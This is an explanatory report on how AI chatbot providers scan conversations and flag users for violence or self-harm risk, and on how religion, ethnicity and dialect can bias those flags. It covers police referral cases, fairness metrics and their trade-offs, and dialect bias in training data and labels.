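# Protected traits as hidden proxies in AI providers' user risk flags

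## How AI providers flag users as a risk

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use software to scan users' conversations for threats of violence, signs of self-harm and other breaches of their rules. When the software finds something, it puts a risk flag on the conversation or the account. A flag can lead to a message with a helpline number, an email to a parent, a closed account or a visit from the police.

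Software that flags users as a risk can produce flags that correlate with religion even if it is never told a user's religion. Religion and ethnicity are protected traits, meaning that discrimination law restricts treating people differently based on them. People seldom state these traits to a chatbot, but they often reveal them through a greeting, a first name, or a question about fasting hours. Any feature that carries information about a protected trait is a proxy for it. Dialect is an awkward case because the law usually doesn't protect it directly, but the way a person writes English often reveals their ethnicity, which the law does protect. If a system has learned to treat a proxy as a sign of danger, it will treat groups differently even though nobody instructed it to, and perhaps without anybody noticing.

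Where that could happen depends on how the flagging works.

### One conversation, from message to decision

OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the process in fair detail. The process is easier to follow with an imaginary user, a student with an essay due on an armed Islamist group. Over three evenings he asks ChatGPT how the group found its recruits, pastes in a sermon for translation, and complains about a landlord who has kept his deposit. Late on the third evening he writes that he could burn the landlord's building down.

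Software does the first review. OpenAI lists classifiers, which score how likely a text is to break a given rule; reasoning models, which are language models that work through the material before judging it; hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files; and blocklists. These tools cover behaviour as well as content. OpenAI also wants its systems to consider long stretches of conversation, because a message that looks harmless alone can look worrying as part of a pattern.

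Hash-matching would find nothing to match in the student's case. A blocklist might react to the name of the group. A classifier might give the sentence about the building a high score, but the system would flag the student only if the score were above a set threshold. OpenAI named no thresholds in the post. A model that reads all three evenings together has the most context, but it may treat the outburst as more serious next to a sermon and questions about recruitment than it would if another student wrote the same words next to an essay on the French Revolution.

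A trained reviewer with limited access to the user's information then looks at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it includes this step because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewer may dismiss the case, lower its priority, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate it for closer review. Dismissal would be the sensible outcome in the student's case.

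Human reviewers will sometimes correct the software's bias, but they see only the cases that reach them. They can remove a wrong flag, but they cannot help a user whom the software wrongly passed over. They also read the same sermon as the software, so it could bias them too. OpenAI did not say in the post whether a dismissed flag stays on the account, which matters if the next reviewer weighs behaviour over time.

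When a reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, the case goes to a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a limited subset. Investigators rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. OpenAI's post doesn't list the criteria, except the test for a police referral, which is a voluntary report to law enforcement. OpenAI makes one when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

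Most enforcement involves only the company and the user. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. The user can appeal. If the student had written about killing himself, ChatGPT would instead have offered local crisis resources, encouraged him to reach out to a professional or someone he trusts, and in the most serious case directed him to emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get a notice if the system detects possible signs of acute distress and human reviewers do too. They learn only what they need to support the child and can't read the conversations. For adults, OpenAI announced a trusted contact, someone the user names in advance for the company to alert.

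OpenAI announced further consequences on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and several such endings may lead to a temporary pause of the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). When recent chats contain "warning signs", ChatGPT will also hold back more of the information that someone could misuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not define this term. Automatic endings seem to leave no room for a reviewer to check the decision first, so any bias in the software would affect the user directly.

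### Tumbler Ridge and the looser test for referrals

The best-known failure of this pipeline happened at a late stage, after both the software and the reviewers had acted. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether its owner had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. The owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) dates to February 2026.

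O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, on 26 February. She said that, based on what the company could see in June 2025, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She also disclosed a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the perpetrator's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

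Under the more flexible test described in the letter, a user may now qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, as long as there may be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol if it discovered the account today. She dated the changes to "the past several months", so at least some of the loosening seems to have come before the shooting but after reviewers had dealt with the account. OpenAI also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated detection of violent activity.

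The reasoning is hard to object to, since someone planning an attack has no need to tell a chatbot the date. But the old test was useful because reviewers can look for a target, means and timing in a text, and these are the same whoever wrote it. Without them, the decision has to depend more on tone, subject matter and the reviewer's idea of how a dangerous person sounds, which makes it easier for a proxy for a protected trait to affect the outcome. OpenAI has published nothing that would settle whether this happens.

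### Right and wrong flags among 1,000 users

Any claim that flags fall unfairly on a group needs a few precisely defined terms. The numbers below are made up and far more favorable than real ones.

| | Pose or face the risk | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group's users who really pose or face the risk (here 20 of 1,000, or 2%). The *flag rate* is the share whom the system flags, rightly or wrongly (64 of 1,000, or 6.4%). The *false positive rate* is the share of users without the risk whom the system flags (49 of 980, or 5%). The *miss rate* is the share of users with the risk whom the system does not flag (5 of 20, or 25%). *Precision* is the share of flagged users who really pose or face the risk (15 of 64, or about 23%).

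People often confuse the false positive rate with precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. A system with a false positive rate of 5% can be wrong in three out of four of its flags, because harmless users far outnumber those who pose a risk. Precision is much lower for rarer dangers. If one user in 10,000 poses the risk, a system with the same error rates screening a million users catches 75 of the 100 who do and wrongly flags 49,995 others, so about one flag in 670 is correct. With so many false flags, human review is hard to do without, and reviewers spend nearly all their time on people who have done nothing.

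Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the provider lowers it, and the system now catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 98 of the 980. The miss rate drops from 25% to 10%, but the false positive rate doubles to 10% and precision falls to about 16%. OpenAI's looser referral test involves the same tradeoff at a later stage. Each stage has its own threshold and therefore its own errors, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it describes. Automated detection correctly flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, and the ban was also correct, but the referral stage missed it.

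The 1,000 users in the original table could include 200 who write in a dialect that the classifier handles badly. Suppose four of these 200 pose the risk and the system flags three of them, while 16 of the other 800 pose it and the system flags 12. Both groups then have a base rate of 2% and a miss rate of 25%. But if 29 of the 49 wrong flags fall on dialect speakers, their false positive rate is 29 of 196, about 15%, compared with 20 of 784, under 3%, for everybody else. Each group gets 32 flags, although one is four times as large as the other. The provider could not see this difference from the overall false positive rate of 5%.

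A real provider can't fill in this table. It can calculate the flag rate by counting flags once it knows who belongs to which group, though finding that out is a problem of its own. The two columns also require knowing which users truly pose a risk, and the provider has no such list. The miss rate is the hardest to determine because it depends on the 936 people no reviewer looked at.

### Flags for support and flags for suspicion

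The table counts every wrong flag as one wrong flag. For the user a great deal depends on what the flag is for.

A flag for support marks someone who may need help. When it is wrong, the person usually just sees a helpline number they didn't need. A notice sent to the wrong parent could do real damage, but failing to flag someone in danger is normally the more serious error, because that person gets no help. A flag for suspicion marks someone who may hurt others or misuse the product, and a person wrongly flagged this way can lose their account or suffer much worse consequences.

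On 24 November 2026, a man in his forties in South Korea, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and ship explosives there. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the message and the user's details to the FBI, which passed them to the Korean police. The police traced him and came to his flat on 2 December with a special unit on standby, but found no explosives. He told them that he had been angry and had sworn as a joke. They decided there was no danger and closed the matter on the spot.

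Whether that was a false positive depends on how the provider defines the risk. He did write the threat, so the flag was right if the risk is "threatens violence", but the police's finding suggests it was wrong if the risk is "would carry it out". Providers have to choose between these definitions before they can compute any of the rates above, and the choice could affect groups differently if people from different places vent in different ways. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), published by the San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet, suggests that Anthropic leans towards the first definition for threats against itself. According to the records it describes, the company filed at least nine police reports during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude chats, and Anthropic handed over identifying information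 even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible.

An audit of support flags should focus mainly on the people the system misses, and an audit of suspicion flags on the people it wrongly flags. Both should still check for the other kind of error, since Tumbler Ridge showed that a missed suspicion can also have serious consequences.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, figures for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations from which the referrals came. OpenAI said the referrals help to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories in support.

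One of the two cases involves a farmer in Brazil. Police arrested him, accusing him of spending two months talking with ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so the referral belongs to the quarter before the one OpenAI was counting. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI may well have stopped a plot, but the case is unresolved and gives little basis for judging 200 others.

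OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. It is to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular measure, such as referrals by country or the number of bans. OpenAI's existing *Trust & transparency* page says that from January to June 2026 the company received 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, and sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material. Government requests are initiated by the state, so these request figures don't show whom OpenAI chooses to report.

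Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year, and gives no explanation for the increase beside the figures. In the same six months, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. The error rate for all bans can't be worked out from this, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every hundred bans, and users who didn't appeal may have broken the rules or may just have moved to another chatbot. Readers also can't tell how many of the bans came from risk flags, because the total covers every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

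Anthropic's police referrals have become public mostly through the police. In late September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office and, a day later, that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the arrest report, in which investigators said that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and that severe statements go to a human team, which decided to report her. The process they described is much like OpenAI's. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. She later told them that she uses AI like a "diary". According to *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* (Downing, 2026), hers was at least the third Claude conversation to reach police since August.

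Anthropic's privacy policy permits such disclosures where the company believes in good faith that they are reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. As written, this is wider than OpenAI's test because it covers property and doesn't mention imminence, but the policy only sets out what the company may do, and Anthropic's reviewers could well apply a stricter standard. It is unknown how often Anthropic makes these disclosures. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), quoting Downing's article, notes that the company's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests and leaves out the referrals that Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

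OpenAI and Anthropic don't break down any of the figures on their transparency pages by religion, ethnicity or dialect. Whether Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish such breakdowns remains an open question. Outsiders couldn't work out the rates for OpenAI or Anthropic either, because neither company's headline figures include how many users its software flags or how many of those flags reviewers dismiss. Even a breakdown of the referral count wouldn't help much, since 200 cases spread over many countries and faiths leave only a handful in most groups. The initial software flags are presumably far more numerous, and both companies have them in their own logs.

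## Deciding which group differences are unfair

Suppose a provider breaks down its flags by group. It has 9 million users in group A and 1 million in group B. In both groups, one user in 100,000 poses the risk, and the system flags 90% of these users. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless users in group A and 0.2% of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
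| True cases | 90 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 81 | 9 |
| False flags | about 9,000 | about 2,000 |
| Flag rate | 0.101% | 0.201% |
| Precision | 0.89% | 0.45% |

Group B makes up 10% of the users but gets 18% of the flags, and a flag on someone in B is half as likely to be correct as a flag on someone in A. Hardly anyone would defend this. Members of B are no more dangerous than members of A, and the system is no better at catching the dangerous ones in B, but it flags harmless members of B twice as often as harmless members of A.

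The provider sees only the 9,081 flags in group A, the 2,009 in group B and, if it has worked them out, the sizes of the groups. Other circumstances could have produced the same counts, and the right response depends on which ones did.

### Three explanations for the same flags

The gap might reflect different base rates. If B contained 20 true cases instead of 10 and the system caught 18 of them, B would have 2,018 flags instead of 2,009, and precision would be 0.89% in both groups. A difference of nine correct flags out of about 2,000 therefore determines whether the system is half as accurate for B or equally accurate for both groups. If base rates do differ, a better classifier may not close the gap, and the provider has to choose which kind of equality to give up. The provider also needs evidence of the difference that doesn't come from its own flags.

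In the table, the gap comes entirely from different error rates. If the system wrongly flagged harmless members of B at the same rate as those of A, it would flag 1,000 of them. The other 1,000 false flags come from something the classifier misclassifies, perhaps a dialect or religious vocabulary, and the provider should find and fix the error.

A badly chosen target is harder to notice. A system learns to predict whatever its makers recorded, which may only resemble what they care about. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that widely used health care algorithms used past spending to identify high-risk patients and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this label bias. In their example, if the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the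 same minor offence, a model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk that Black people pose.

An AI provider is likely to record whether a reviewer upheld the flag. Say reviewers wrongly uphold 1% of the false flags in each group. That adds 90 apparent true cases in A and 20 in B, so the recorded base rate becomes roughly 2 in 100,000 for A and 3 in 100,000 for B. Members of B look about 50% more dangerous, only because B had more false flags for its size. If reviewers make this mistake only for B, its recorded precision rises to 1.4%, well above A's 0.89%, and flags appear more accurate for the group that the system treats worse. Changing the threshold won't fix this. The provider needs a better target, or labels from people who don't know whom the system flagged.

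### Why the measures can't all be equal

The choice between kinds of equality comes from a short piece of algebra that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to link the measures. A group of N users with base rate p contains pN true cases and (1 − p)N harmless users. With a miss rate of m, the system correctly flags (1 − m)pN of them. With a false positive rate of f, it wrongly flags f(1 − p)N. With a precision of v, there are (1 − v)/v false flags for every correct one. Dividing the false flags by the correct ones must give the same ratio, and solving for f yields

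f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Group A has about 111 false flags for each correct one, so its f is 0.00001 × 111 × 0.9, or 0.1%. Group B has about 222, so its f is 0.2%.

A provider can change f, v and m by changing its system, but p belongs to the group. If p differs between groups, at least one of the other three has to differ as well, unless the system never errs. If B really had 20 true cases, the provider could match any two of A's figures but not all three:

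| B with 20 true cases | Correct flags | False flags | False positive rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false positive rate as in A | 9 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 55% | 0.89% |
| Precision and miss rate as in A | 18 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 10% | 0.89% |
| False positive rate and miss rate as in A | 18 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.8% |

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. The two findings are compatible. In the data, which came from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because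 these rates differed, ratings that were equally precise for both groups had to have different error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They required calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same probability in each group. They also required both groups to have the same average score among true cases and the same average score among harmless people. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

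Their theorem also covers approximate equality, but they measure the gaps by subtraction, which can hide large relative differences when a danger is rare. Base rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000 differ by only 0.001 percentage points, though one is twice the other. A provider could truthfully report that all the rates in the opening table are equal to within one percentage point. Audits of rare risks should therefore compare groups by the ratio of their rates.

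A provider also can't avoid deciding which group differences are unfair by hiding the trait more thoroughly. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), when base rates differ between groups, removing group information from the data both overall and within each outcome class also removes everything the system could have used to predict the outcome.

None of this excuses the system in the opening table. Its base rates are equal, so the theorems allow the provider to equalise everything. A provider that cites the theorems should first show that base rates differ. The proofs also treat base rates as fixed, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes, but they may change. If harmless members of B tire of being under suspicion and leave, the base rate among those who stay goes up.

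Amsterdam ran into the conflict with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. In the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city promised that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The data in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that, among applicants who needed no investigation, the original model wrongly flagged 43.88% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86% of those with it. This difference in false positive rates suggests bias against foreigners. But precision suggests bias against the Dutch, since 39.60% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.33% for the others.

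These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so the label itself may have been part of the problem. To spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, the city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants who are wrongly flagged. Reweighting the training cases nearly achieved this, but the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city shelved it.

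### Equal flag rates

The simplest fairness rule is that a system must flag the same share of users in every group. A provider can check this without knowing which users are dangerous, so reviewers' mistakes about who is dangerous can't distort the result.

Equal flag rates and equal error rates can conflict. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh (2026) advises checking whether base rates differ before relying on equal flag rates. For rare dangers the conflict is tiny, because nearly all flags are false. If group B had twice group A's base rate and the same error rates, the system would flag 0.102% of B and 0.101% of A. A twofold gap in flag rates for something this rare is therefore almost entirely a gap in false positives, and the provider can find it by counting flags.

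Requiring equal flag rates does harm when the risk is more common. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 150 times the base rate in the example. If the figure were 0.15% in one group and 0.3% in another, a system with the example's lower error rates would flag 0.23% of the first group and 0.37% of the second. Limiting flags in the second group to 0.23% would leave more than a fifth of its at-risk users without help, even if every flag in that group were correct.

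Requiring equal flag rates also doesn't restrict which members of each group are flagged. The provider in the main example could comply by flagging another 9,000 members of A at random, without making B any better off.

### Equal error rates

Equal false positive rates protect people who have done nothing wrong. Chouldechova showed that if a flag brings a fixed penalty, the difference in average punishment between harmless members of two groups is that penalty times the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If a flag led to a 30-day suspension, every 1,000 harmless users would lose a total of 60 days of access in group B and 30 in group A.

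Corbett-Davies and Goel object that a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose a million schoolchildren join group B and ask only for help with homework. The number of harmless users in B doubles, its false flags stay at 2,000, and its false positive rate falls to 0.1%. The gap between the groups disappears, although the system treats nobody in B any better. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The rate averages over everyone in the group, including people nowhere near the threshold, which is where discrimination happens. Groups with different distributions of risk will usually have different error rates even if the system applies the same standard to everyone.

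A provider could also equalise the rates by making its predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of black defendants in the Broward data less accurate until their false positive rate matched that of white defendants. By then the scores were barely better than random, so detention would have been largely a matter of chance.

This objection is serious, but comparing similar users partly answers it. An auditor can leave out conversations about homework and compare harmless users who discussed violence, or who wrote about the same armed group. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of white defendants of being rated high-risk. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72 times. Adjustment can also hide bias if the factors adjusted for are themselves the result of bias,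 as prior arrests may well be.

### One threshold for everyone

The main alternative is to estimate each person's risk as well as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that this rule does the most good for a given amount of harm, provided that the estimates are right and a mistake does equal harm whoever suffers it. The best way to equalise flag rates or false positive rates is to use a different threshold for each group.

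"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" uses data on 3,377 Broward County defendants to estimate how fairness rules would affect violent crime if courts detained 30% of defendants. Compared with applying a single risk threshold to everyone, detaining black and white defendants at equal rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and giving the two groups equal false positive rates would raise it by 7%. But the single threshold would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of those who were black and 14% of those who were white.

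The right threshold depends on the stakes. If preventing one attack is worth 200 reviews, the provider should review anyone whose risk is at least 0.5%. In the main example, B's precision is 0.45%. People who each have a risk of at least 0.5% can't average 0.45%, so the provider must be flagging some members of B who are below the threshold, and supporters of a single threshold should object too. If the threshold were 0.3%, a precision of 0.45% wouldn't show this, because B's flagged users might all meet the threshold but be closer to it than the other group's.

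A single threshold can be unfair even when scores are calibrated, because the scores may be less informative for one group. Suppose that in each of two groups, A and B, 1,000 users write that they will kill someone and one of them means it. In A the system recognises 900 as joking and scores them at zero, which leaves 100 people with a score of 1%. In B it can't recognise the jokes, so it gives all 1,000 a score of 0.1%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.05% flags 100 people in A and 1,000 in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about banks that judged loan applicants only by neighbourhood and so turned away creditworthy people in poorer areas. The remedy is to use better information. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that an inaccurate classifier always departs from the single standard to some degree. A provider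 with 100 true cases among 10 million users would struggle to show that its scores are accurate enough.

The assumption of equal harm is also doubtful, because a police visit may do more damage to a family with insecure residence papers than to their neighbours. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harm could justify different thresholds.

A related view puts precision first. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across groups, and treats the distribution of benefits as a separate matter of justice. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies that nobody treats a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees no reason to judge algorithms differently. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that most of the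 other statistical criteria aren't necessary for fairness. According to a paper summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his argument doesn't apply to most machine learning systems, because they judge a person by data about many others. Whoever is right, precision is a risky main measure for a provider, since a few reviewer mistakes were enough to reverse the result in the example above.

### The same decision for the same conduct

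Many people would say, more simply, that two users who do the same thing should get the same decision. The student with the sermon and a student with an essay on the French Revolution wrote the same sentence about burning down a building, so the system should flag both or neither. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the general idea that similar people should get similar predictions to work by Dwork and colleagues in 2012. This idea suits conversations well because the provider can compare decisions on similar texts without knowing users' true intentions or any group's base rate.

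Deciding what counts as the same conduct is difficult. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues study a version of this standard that requires equal treatment of people who match on "legitimate" factors, and point out that it requires nothing if every factor counts as legitimate. A rule that flags everyone who translates a sermon and later mentions fire applies to all users alike, yet it would mostly flag religious users. Somebody has to decide that the sermon is irrelevant, because no formula can determine which factors are legitimate.

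Identical words can also carry different risks. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, but more than 60% of the men with that score did. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a score that ignores sex is unfair to women. Similarly, an idiom that sounds like a threat in standard English may be a harmless boast in a dialect, and a system that ignores dialect would treat speakers of that dialect unfairly. The comparison has to be between messages with the same meaning in context, and judging that meaning takes readers who know the dialect.

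### Choosing measures for suspicion and for support

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, offer a useful way to decide which group differences are unfair. They call a prediction polar if the person it is about always prefers one result. A defendant's risk score is polar because the defendant always wants a low one, whereas a patient choosing a treatment with a doctor usually wants an accurate score, as the doctor does. Suspicion flags are clearly polar, since no harmless user wants one. A helpline message is close to non-polar. Its nearest counterpart may be the diabetes screening that Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues discuss in a later rewrite of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, where there are enough tests for everyone.

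For suspicion flags, the main warning sign should be a difference between groups in the false positive rate. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which presents an audit toolkit, likewise recommends watching false positives where an intervention could hurt people. The toolkit lets auditors set a tolerance, such as a ratio between groups of 0.8 to 1.25. The ratio in the main example is 2, well outside that range. When a ratio exceeds the tolerance, comparing decisions on similar conduct can show whether the system is reacting to a proxy. The flag rate can stand in for the false positive rate as long as true cases are very rare.

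*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A first software flag only triggers a second look, but that look involves a stranger reading private conversations, and any bias in the first stage affects who reaches the later ones. The false positive rate therefore matters before human review as well as before a police referral, though a provider can reasonably accept a higher rate before human review.

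Equal false positive rates are hardest to defend when one group really does contain more dangerous users. Requiring them could then mean missing an attack that a single threshold would have caught. That risk deserves weight, but the identity sets a demanding standard of proof, because with equal precision and equal miss rates, one group's false positive rate can be double the other's only if its base rate is also double. A provider that justifies the gap this way should show a difference of about that size using evidence independent of its flags, and should still check whether the classifier works equally well for both groups.

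For support flags, the miss rate should come first, and Saleiro and colleagues give the same advice for assistive interventions. Miss rates are hard to measure, though, and equal miss rates are a morally weak standard because a provider could achieve them by getting worse at helping the group it serves well. The provider should therefore aim to lower the higher miss rate and report both rates, not only the gap between them.

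Some flags meant to support users end in coercion. Paulus and Kent count involuntary commitment among the decisions people experience as punitive, and a police visit can feel much the same to someone who only wanted to talk. A self-harm flag may need both measures, with miss rates for the step that shows users a helpline number and false positive rates for the step that sends police to their homes.

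## Finding how a trait gets into a flag

A provider that wrongly flags group B twice as often as group A still has to find out why. The cause may be a decision made years earlier, such as which web pages to leave out of a language model's training data. The table covers the system from training text to bans, which can become training data for the next version.

| Place to look | How a trait can enter | What to ask for |
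|---|---|---|
| Training text | Filters remove more of one group's writing | Removal rates by dialect |
| Labels | Annotators misread a dialect or a religious phrase | New labels from people who know it |
| Reward model | It scores standard wording higher | Scores for the same content in two dialects |
| Keyword lists | A listed word is ordinary speech in one group | Hits per word, and how many reviewers dismissed |
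| Language, location, name | The signal reveals religion or ethnicity | Scores with the signal blanked out |
| Account rules | Small gaps add up over many messages | Flag rates per user as well as per message |
| Past enforcement | Closer watching yields more recorded violations | Violations found in a random sample |

Most of the research concerns African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans use. The research deals mainly with offensive language, not with threats or talk of suicide, and little of it covers religion. An auditor can use it to decide where to look, but not to predict the size of the gap in a risk flag.

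### Why deleting the trait doesn't remove it

A chatbot provider may have no religion or ethnicity field that it could delete from the system's inputs to keep those traits out of its flags. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out that every conversation is in some dialect, even if it may never mention the user's identity.

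In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested how well a prompt's dialect can be identified from a language model's internal state. Yang gave nine open models the same reasoning problems in African American English and standard American English, recorded each model's internal state just before it answered, and trained a simple classifier on those states. The classifier identified the dialect with at least 99% accuracy for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. A risk classifier built on such a model could easily learn to use dialect if dialect helped predict the training labels, though this result doesn't prove that the models use dialect when they judge risk.

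Removing the most telling words doesn't help much either, because weak clues add up. Suppose 10% of users belong to a group, and five unrelated writing habits are each twice as common among them as among everyone else. Seeing one of these habits in a user's writing raises the chance that the user belongs to the group to only about 18%, but seeing all five raises it to about 78% (odds of 32 to 9).

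Stated identity and dialect can have opposite effects. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small open models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but hardly any when the instruction imitated African American English. The study measured refusals, not risk flags, and the researchers wrote the single line of dialect themselves. Still, deleting statements of identity from those prompts would not have removed the effect of dialect.

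### Text that filters remove

Developers filter web pages before training a language model on them. Some filters look for words on a blocklist, while others score a page for toxicity or for its resemblance to approved text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that dialects get filtered out because language-identification software handles them unreliably and because a filter fitted to a narrow set of texts keeps text that resembles that set.

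*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages whose makers had dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist. This removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, but 6.2% of those in English associated with white writers. Only 31% of the removed pages fell into clusters that were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science or law.

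Automated filters can have the same problem as blocklists. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 of them and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. They also checked the software that had sorted the pages by dialect. Native speakers found features of African American English in only 23% of the C4 pages that the software had rated at least 90% likely to be in that dialect. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

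*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* used the same software, so its 42% may partly reflect pages about hip-hop rather than people's everyday writing. The direction of the finding is probably right, because Deas and colleagues found with a separate grammar detector that the blocklist made every dialect feature they tracked rarer.

Models trained on little text in a dialect should be worse at predicting it, and Yang found that all nine models tested were. On average, they assigned each fragment of dialect text roughly 43% less probability than a fragment of the standard version. None of these studies traced a missing web page to a wrong risk flag, so this pathway is plausible but unproven. A provider that trains its own models can compare removal rates on a sample of text, but one that builds its flagging on somebody else's model usually can't, and would do better to start with the labels.

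### Labels from people and from models

A classifier learns what is dangerous or offensive from labelled examples. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), the classic study of how dialect affects this process, examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which crowdworkers had sorted into categories such as "offensive", "abusive" and "none". In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". Those particular tweets may have been more offensive, so the researchers also looked at what classifiers learned from the collections.

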